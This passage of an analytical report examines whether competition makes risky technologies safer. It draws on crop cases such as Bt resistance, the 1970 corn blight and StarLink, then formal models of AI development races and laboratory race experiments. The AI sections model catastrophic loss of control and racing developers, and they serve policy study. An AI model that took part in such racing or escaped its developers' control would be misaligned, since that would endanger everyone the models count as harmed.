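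A sole seller might protect pests' susceptibility to Bt better than several competing sellers would, because resistance would destroy its own future sales. If one of ten equal sellers insisted on refuges, it would mostly be protecting its rivals' sales, and it could lose customers to a less strict company. But a sole seller also earns more today by selling more Bt seed, and it has less reason to worry about sales after its patent expires.

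The pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton, shows how much a modified crop's results depend on the growers. Farmers in Arizona and India planted cotton with the same Monsanto protein. Those in Arizona planted refuges for a decade and then joined a programme that released millions of sterile moths, and in 2018 the US government declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton. Most Indian growers ignored the refuge rules. By about 2010 pink bollworms in Gujarat resisted the original protein, and within a few years they also resisted its successor, which combined two proteins. The refuges may not explain the whole difference, since Indian farms are also much smaller and harder to inspect, but the number of suppliers doesn't explain it either.

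### The corn leaf blight of 1970

A corn plant has both male tassels and female ears. To make hybrid seed, a company must stop the plants it has chosen as mothers from pollinating themselves, and for decades companies hired crews every summer to pull the tassels off. In the 1950s breeders began using Texas cytoplasm, a trait that made the mother plants' pollen sterile and that mothers passed on to all their offspring. The trait saved so much labour that competing companies adopted it widely, and by 1970 about 85 per cent of American corn carried it.

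Texas cytoplasm also made corn extremely sensitive to a toxin from one strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that corn with this cytoplasm suffered badly from the disease, but American breeders did not act on the warning. In the warm, wet summer of 1970 the strain spread from the South through the Corn Belt. It destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop, worth roughly $1 billion at the time, and some southern farmers lost nearly everything.

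Competition had given farmers a choice of brands whose plants shared the same weakness. A Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from the shares of cytoplasm types instead of companies would have exceeded 7,000. Competition also encouraged the uniformity. A company that kept paying crews to pull tassels would have had higher costs than its rivals, and its only advantage would have been resistance to a disease that its customers had never seen. Buyers don't pay for safety they can't recognise, as the economic models predict.

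The blight therefore disproves the claim that competition reliably brings diversity. It does not show that a monopolist would have done better, since a monopolist would have saved the same wages by not pulling tassels. The competing companies recovered quickly. They went back to pulling tassels, grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places such as Hawaii, and had replaced most of the vulnerable seed by 1972.

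### StarLink corn and unlicensed Bt cotton

In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a Bt corn from Aventis CropScience, for animal feed and industrial use only. Its protein broke down slowly in digestion, so regulators could not rule out allergic reactions. Farmers were supposed to keep the corn out of human food, but some said nobody had told them. The corn was also hard to keep separate, because grain elevators mix corn from many farms and pollen blows between fields.

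In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, although StarLink grew on less than 0.5 per cent of American corn land. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that the contamination lowered the price of American corn by about 7 per cent for at least a year. Government scientists tested blood from 28 people who had reported possible allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them. The measured damage was therefore economic, and much of it fell on farmers who had never planted StarLink.

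Aventis withdrew the product within weeks, and the EPA stopped approving engineered crops for feed alone. The company, which had a tiny market share, had sold the crop on the condition that thousands of farmers and grain handlers would keep it separate, and they couldn't. That is enough to explain the episode without market concentration or a race between companies.

Engineered seed also escaped in India, with better results for many of the farmers who planted it. When bollworms ruined much of Gujarat's cotton in 2001, fields of a hybrid called Navbharat 151 survived. Monsanto's Indian partner, Mahyco, tested the plants and found Monsanto's Bt gene, which the hybrid's seller had no licence to use. India had not yet approved any Bt cotton. The national regulator ordered the crop destroyed, but farmers objected, and officials left most of it standing. In March 2002 the regulator approved Mahyco's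 own Bt cotton.

Unlicensed seed kept spreading, partly because it was much cheaper than Mahyco's. Farmers said they sprayed less and harvested more. Stephen Morse, Richard Bennett and Yousouf Ismael surveyed growers in Gujarat and found that approved Bt cotton earned the most, but unlicensed Bt hybrids still did better than conventional cotton. Seed saved from those hybrids did less well, because some plants lacked the gene. Buyers of unlicensed seed also had no guarantee of what was in the packet, and sellers had no duty to supply refuge seed. That may have hastened the bollworm's resistance, though most growers of approved seed also didn't plant refuges.

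The escape weakened a monopoly and benefited farmers, but it did not by itself lower the price of approved seed. That price fell by more than half in 2006, after the state of Andhra Pradesh took Monsanto's Indian joint venture to the national competition commission and capped what the venture could charge.

### Correction by courts, regulators and scientists

Rival companies did little to correct these harms, though some tried. Rob Robinson and Sonny Beck, who ran independent seed companies, both warned the EPA that farmers were buying dicamba-tolerant soybeans to protect their crops from drift. But Beck had sold more than a million bags of them in 2018. A company that refused to sell them would have lost those customers without reducing the drift.

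University researchers counted the acres damaged by dicamba and found the resistant rootworms, and public plant pathologists identified the fungus behind the 1970 blight. Much of this work requires seed and chemicals from companies, which have sometimes refused to provide them. Regulators took StarLink off the market, but they had approved it on a condition that farmers could not meet.

American courts forced the EPA to reconsider dicamba and made Monsanto and BASF pay for some of the damage, but they were slow. The first challenge to summer spraying was still undecided when the 2016 approval expired. In June 2026 the Supreme Court limited injured people's ability to sue. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, blamed it for his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Supreme Court ruled seven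 to two that federal pesticide law blocks such claims. States may not require labelling that differs from federal requirements, and the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

The Supreme Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA has long considered glyphosate unlikely to do so, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency called it a probable carcinogen in 2015. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said in dissent that the ruling left Durnell "without a remedy" (KIOS's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026)).

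People can still sue over a product's design, or for fraud or negligence. Three plaintiffs did so in the first Roundup trial after the ruling, and a Missouri jury rejected all their claims on 30 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Monsanto Wins First Roundup® (Glyphosate) Trial*. Bader had argued that the dicamba system was badly designed and that the companies had failed to warn of drift. A grower with the same complaint today could still make the design claim but might lose the failure-to-warn claim, because the ruling applies at least where the EPA has evaluated the risk (National Law Review's *SCOTUS*). The EPA evaluated the risk of dicamba drift in 2016, when it approved the label that it expected to prevent drift.

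## Mathematical models of competition in a risky race

Economists and philosophers have also modelled a technology that, unlike those crops, could destroy its own developers along with everyone else. Even a selfish developer then has a reason to be careful. Most of the models are about AI, and they show how strong that reason remains when several developers are racing.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that many later authors have started from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

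A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then win and expect to get about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

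s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is s = Δ / e, or complete safety if its lead exceeds the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. Although the second team doesn't win in either case, the leader gives up most of its safety to stay ahead of it.

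More teams usually mean a smaller lead. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The capabilities of *n* teams split that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size. The lead is one of these, so it averages μ / (*n* + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. If μ and the enmity are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

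The maximum μ determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is 5, the best team is often too far ahead for any rival to catch it by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. The following table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
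|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| No capabilities, not even its own | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% |

In every case, the race is safest when teams do not know any team's capability. Teams that know everyone's capability can tell when the race is close, which is when cutting safety is most likely to change who wins.

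Extra teams reduce the risk only in the fifth row. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the risk with two teams is about 5 per cent or lower. When the risk is higher than that, extra teams increase it.

Lowering the enmity always helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms value the chosen causes as highly as their own winnings, pledging half the profits has the same effect as halving their enmity. In the example above, with a lead of 0.2, cutting the enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubled the leader's safety. The firms would also have to believe that the winner will pay, even though it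 might by then be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In the first model, teams trade speed for safety, but their money and staff are not limited. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. Resources spent on speed improve a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Those spent on safety make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, but delay its arrival.

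They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk. A firm that owned the whole pool could not lose the race, so going faster would only bring the prize sooner. When several firms share the pool, going faster also helps a firm beat its rivals to the prize, so each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed, leaving less for safety across the industry. AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

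There is also a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from building AGI. Above it, the expected value of building AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A firm that stays out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

For example, suppose that safe AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. A catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of one is 40 per cent whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But a firm whose rival wins expects −40, which is 30 worse than winning.

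A worse catastrophe wouldn't change this. If it reduced every firm's payoff by 1,000, winning would be worth −370 and losing −400, and the difference would still be 30. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the harm cancels out in the same way in a model of when to deploy AGI. It appears in every player's payoff, so its size does not deter anyone from going first.

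The critical size also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, they also make AGI safer, because firms spend enough of the extra on safety, but in a larger industry they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in one with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

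### The most reckless developer

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about crowded races. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict what they build. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but if any player's product crosses an unknown threshold, everyone dies.

The chance of crossing the threshold depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A more careful player gives up some chance of winning without making the world any safer. All the players therefore loosen their restrictions to the same level, which depends only on the player who most wants to win.

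Let *N* be the number of players, and let *v* be the value of winning to the keenest player, measured against a loss of 1 from catastrophe. Let *a* be how strongly the contest favours the strongest product. If the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + v/N) / (a × v)].

The table shows the results when a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, so that *v* is 0.1.

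| Players | Weak advantage for the strongest (a = 3) | Strong advantage (a = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

In one model, a single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. The danger is greatest with two developers and falls with each one added. A developer that slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but a resulting catastrophe would kill it in either case.

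These figures are for the safest equilibrium, the safest set of choices that no player would want to change alone. There is always a worse equilibrium in which everybody drops all restrictions, because no single player can then reduce the danger by being careful.

Polborn's two papers both conclude that two rivals are more dangerous than one developer, but they differ on whether a third makes things worse. The difference comes from the models' assumptions, not from new evidence. In the first paper, restrictions reduce only a player's competitive strength, so a new player doesn't leave the others with less to spend on safety. In the second, firms share a fixed pool, so each new firm does leave the others with less.

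### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

None of these results shows how much time would be lost to a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates this for a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each always uses 5 per cent for safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A catastrophe at any of the labs would wipe out all three.

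Delay has a benefit in this model because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime. Gan adds up the danger in every month of the takeoff and measures how much one more month of delay would reduce the total. A lab keeps slowing down as long as a month's delay reduces the danger by more than some minimum, which Gan calls the hurdle. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate *r*, the cost of waiting a month for the payoff. For *N* racing labs it is

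N × r + k × (N − 1) × w,

where *w* is the share of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner as a prize, and *k* is how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning it.

Multiplying *r* by *N* reflects what Gan calls the hazard externality. When one of three labs speeds up, it adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together, but it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and ignores the danger to the other two. The rest of the hurdle comes from the contest, since a head start takes the prize from rivals. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *k* at 7.5 per cent and *w* at one half. Under a common rule, labs would then accept a month's delay for a 0.25 per cent cut in danger, but a racing lab would demand a cut of about 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much.

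| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
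| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, and chose the value of *k* that makes labs in the model behave that way. The table therefore shows only how much a common rule would help if the scenario were right.

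The 69-month figure also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By the end of that period, they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, which is how they could finish while using so little of it for research. If the race took 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would lengthen it to 84. If it took less than about 13 months, no value of *k* would make labs choose the assumed level of research.

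The common rule is also the best one for the labs. It does not account for people outside the industry who would die in a catastrophe, or for customers who would wait longer for better AI.

Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, instead of 75 per cent. A common rule then cuts the chance to 3.8 per cent, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In the 75 per cent case, removing the contest for the prize eliminates an average of 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing. The share is 91 per cent if the contest is removed first and 39 per cent if it is removed after the externality, the danger that labs impose on one another, because each force strengthens the other. In the 25 per cent case the average is 44 per cent, so the externality matters more than the contest.

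In Gan's table, the race is faster with more labs, partly because he divides a fixed total danger among them. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the industry grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

### One careful lab, or all of them

A lab that worries about the race could slow down alone. In Gan's 75 per cent case, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. The same limit would reduce that chance about four times as much if it bound all three labs.

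Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, rivals respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds that the response depends on the prize and the number of labs. When labs are nearly level, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab will be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller than that, the others speed up. The multiple is zero for two labs, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to three for three labs and eight for four. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are fewer labs.

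Requiring more safety work doesn't stop the race either. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the labs would use all the rest for capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on research. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

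The race would slow if every lab published each capability finding immediately. The labs would all work from the same knowledge, so a lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself and couldn't improve its odds of winning the prize. The externality would also disappear. One lab's extra research would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three labs had done it, and would add a third as much danger. Each lab would therefore weigh benefit against danger in the same proportion as under the common rule, and would choose the same slow pace.

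Schumpeter feared that firms would stop inventing if rivals could copy them at once, but in Gan's model the same effect makes the industry safe. The result requires every lab to publish everything, so it need not contradict Scott Alexander's criticism of OpenAI, in which the careless Dr. Amoral keeps his own work secret and overtakes the careful Dr. Good by using Dr. Good's published work. The result weakens if labs publish late or hold some research back. Foreign rivals could read the findings without publishing their own, and so could attackers, whom the model leaves out. Someone would also have to enforce publication, which may be no easier than enforcing a speed limit.

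### Stopping together

Gan's labs choose a constant pace, whereas the two firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) choose when to stop. Each firm advances its technology steadily until it stops for good. Its earnings rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and ends only when both firms have stopped.

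If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race goes at least as far as a monopolist would go, but no further than a firm would go if it assumed that its rival had already frozen its technology. A firm can safely stop at that upper limit because its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. In one example, the monopolist stops at a technology level of about 1.9 and the upper limit is about 3.5, where the risk of disaster at any moment is nearly twice as high.

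The race is more dangerous when firms are slower to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses profits to a rival that hasn't noticed, and the rival's progress may still destroy it. If this delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. With a short delay, they always stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first, and they overshoot the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. In an example from the July draft of *Racing to Ruin*, an endless race is possible only when the average delay is more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster.

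Faster news can also do harm if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster, waiting for proof is too risky, and willing firms can stop together at an agreed moment. If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 times the average wait, each firm prefers to see the other stop first, so neither stops. If news takes less than 0.56 times the average wait, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A treaty with mediocre monitoring could therefore work less well than one with almost none.

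When the danger is high enough, firms in this model want to stop if their rivals do. That is different from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates where the difference lies. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control and *D* the cost of doom, and let *d* be the probability that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − d)W − dD, which is less than 0 when

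d > W / (W + D).

The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if doom is only as bad as winning is good. Above the threshold, a side that is sure the other will pause prefers to pause too. But a side that is sure the other will build prefers to build, because the risk of doom is the same either way and building gives it a chance of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. There are two equilibria, one in which both sides pause and one in which both build, and both sides prefer the first.

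The cost of losing the race doesn't appear in the threshold, because fear of a rival's victory is a reason to build only if the rival is building. It therefore can't tempt anyone to break a pause that both sides trust. The essay concludes that a treaty would mainly need a way for each side to verify that the other had stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further, arguing that racing is in nobody's interest. They think a race would make nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less effective, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. In the essay's terms, they think *d* and *D* are larger than people believe and *W* is smaller.

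The labs in Gan's model do have a reason to cheat on an agreement. Each would gain by going slightly faster than the agreed pace, since that would add little danger and improve its odds of winning the prize. The essay allows only two choices, building or not building, so nobody can cheat a little. This suggests that an agreement to go slowly needs stronger enforcement than an agreement to stop.

### If the assumptions fail

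Most of these results assume that precautions slow a team down. If precautions made an AI better instead, the team with the highest c + s would win Armstrong's race, and every team would choose complete safety however many rivals it had. In practice, a race could encourage the precautions that customers will pay for, but tests that protect only people who aren't customers would still put a team at a disadvantage.

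Slowing down helps only if the extra time makes the technology safer. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge stopped growing, delay would only leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer. Labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for a pause therefore depends on how much safety research can achieve before more advanced systems exist to study.

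The models also assume that a catastrophe hits every competitor equally. If it ruined only the firm that caused it, a firm in the earlier example would get −10 by winning and 0 by staying out, so the race for a worthless prize would end. If it killed strangers but spared the developers, the developers would lose their selfish reason for caution, and one developer would no longer be reliably safer than two. A pause would also be harder to maintain, because *D* would be small and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

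Finally, the models of teams and firms count any win without a catastrophe as a success, whatever the winner does with its power. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent with one developer and 50 per cent with five. If a lone developer that avoided catastrophe had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of doing equally great harm with its power, and having five developers would prevent that harm, then five would be safer than one. The formulas for how leads, enmity and prizes affect accidents would still hold, but they would not be enough to decide how many developers there should be.

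## Laboratory race games and statistical studies of other industries

The race models describe how developers would behave if they consistently pursued their own interests. Researchers have tested parts of these models by paying people to play race games in the laboratory, and by comparing firms in other industries that face many rivals with firms that face few.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one anonymous opponent. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5.

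The unsafe choice also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.

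At the end of the race, only the winner or players who tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

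The table shows the average number of points a player could expect from sticking to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels, a pair does much better if both players always choose the safe option, but a player can beat an always-safe rival by making just one unsafe choice. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe choice carries a 10 per cent risk and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Each player therefore has a reason to be slightly less safe than the other.

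After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices.

A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But the three groups played in different months and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent and 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after allowing for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

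The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For a player who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 83 per cent, enough to lift a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. If position made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong nearly one time in twenty. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect is not statistically significant if each player's first move is excluded. After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect reversed, and being further ahead was associated with more unsafe play.

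Position is also hard to separate from habit in this game. Each unsafe choice adds half a step, so a player is behind exactly when he has chosen Unsafe less often than his opponent. This guarantees that winners choose Unsafe more often than losers. Little therefore follows from the gap of 16 percentage points that Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found in their reanalysis of the data, *Humans Are More Diverse*.

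A more basic limit is that every participant had exactly one rival. The experiment shows how people with a rival respond to what that rival does, but no group developed the technology alone, so it cannot show that rivalry makes people act less safely.

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same game, and a version with three to five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, average rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 per cent across models. Adding players had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, one model chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and another did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Adding players also changed the payments, so even a consistent trend would have been hard to interpret. When the team questioned a small model about the game, it recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state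 of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

### Simulated players

The experiment grew out of computer simulations in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gave simulated players three strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, or start safe and then copy the opponent. Unsafe players move *s* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they lose everything in a disaster.

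In a short race, the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe players each expect half the prize. Two unsafe players also expect half, and they get it *s* times sooner, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The players are therefore better off if everyone is safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play spreads only at a higher level of risk. Against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, a safe player ties half the time and loses half the time, and so expects a quarter of the prize. An unsafe player expects three-quarters, *s* times sooner, if no disaster occurs. Safe play therefore does better only when

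p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, the players would all be better off if everyone played safely, but unsafe play takes over. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues find that safety rules would make the players worse off. That conclusion counts only the players' own gains and losses, so it does not apply to a technology whose accidents injure strangers. In a very long race, everyday earnings matter more than the distant prize, and safe play usually wins without regulation.

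The pattern of connections between players can also matter. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), unsafe play became much less common when a few players had many connections and most had few, but it hardly changed when players sat on a grid with equal numbers of neighbours. The paper suggests that a regulator could influence a whole industry through its best-connected companies, though this assumes that companies imitate successful neighbours as the simulated players do.

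People were much less sensitive to risk than the simulations predict. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model for their experiment. When its players strongly imitate successful strategies, the model predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels. People played unsafely 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. The model comes close to these figures only when its players imitate success very weakly and often switch strategy at random.

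Both the experiment and most of the simulations leave out what makes an AI race frightening, which is that a catastrophe would harm the losers too. In the laboratory race, falling behind protects a player because only the winner can suffer the setback. The stakes also differ in more than size, since someone who risks £2 on a stranger's next move has no staff, investors or regulator to answer to and still receives a participation fee after a disaster.

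### Experiments that varied competition

A much larger project did compare people who were competing with people who were not. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams around the world to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs, chosen at random, with 18,123 participants. They published every result, so no team could withhold an inconvenient one.

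Competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average, by 0.09 of a standard deviation, which is less than half of what psychologists usually call a small effect. The true effect also appeared to vary widely between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest showed no clear effect.

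One team's result resembles the claim about falling behind. Participants played a number-guessing game against an opponent and then took a test of honesty. According to Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?* (2023), an article by one of the researchers, only the losers became more dishonest, by about a third of a standard deviation. This analysis was also unplanned. Two unplanned results that agree are worth testing properly, but they don't yet establish that losing makes people cut corners.

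### English hospitals

Real industries have higher stakes than laboratory games, but nobody assigns their competitors at random. England's National Health Service (NHS) comes closest to an experiment, because the government twice changed how hospitals competed and researchers tracked deaths after heart attacks both times.

From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care on patients' behalf and could bargain over price. They knew little about quality, and the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, found that death rates after heart attacks were slightly higher where more hospitals competed, after allowing for differences in patients and hospitals.

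Competitive areas are mostly cities, which could differ from the countryside in ways the study missed. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, therefore followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, which a lasting difference between town and country would not explain.

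The journal version, *Competition and quality* by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, adds that competition shortened waiting times, which buyers could easily see. But at hospitals with more rivals, more patients died who might have lived, and buyers could not easily see this.

In 2006 the government replaced price bargaining for most treatments with a fixed payment to hospitals for each type of case, and required family doctors to offer patients a choice of hospitals. A hospital could then attract patients only by being better, nearer or quicker. Economists who studied industries with government-set prices, such as airlines, had long predicted that firms facing fixed prices would compete on quality as long as the price exceeded the cost of serving another customer.

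Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the change. A good hospital attracts patients from its rivals, which makes its market look more concentrated. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of concentration, they calculated each hospital's Herfindahl-Hirschman index from where patients would be expected to go, given factors such as distance.

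Death rates were higher in less concentrated markets before the reform, as in the earlier studies, but lower there afterwards. Where the concentration index was 10 per cent lower, the death rate in hospital from heart attacks was about 2.5 per cent lower, or a third of a percentage point off an average of 13.2 per cent. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and spending did not rise. Without adjustments for patients, staff and local health, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths is less than half as large and not statistically significant, but the effect on deaths from all causes is still clear.

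Zack Cooper and his co-authors similarly found in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) that heart-attack deaths fell faster for patients in more competitive areas after the reforms took effect. Gaynor and his co-authors calculate that the two studies' estimates are nearly the same, at about 0.3 percentage points a year for a typical difference in competition.

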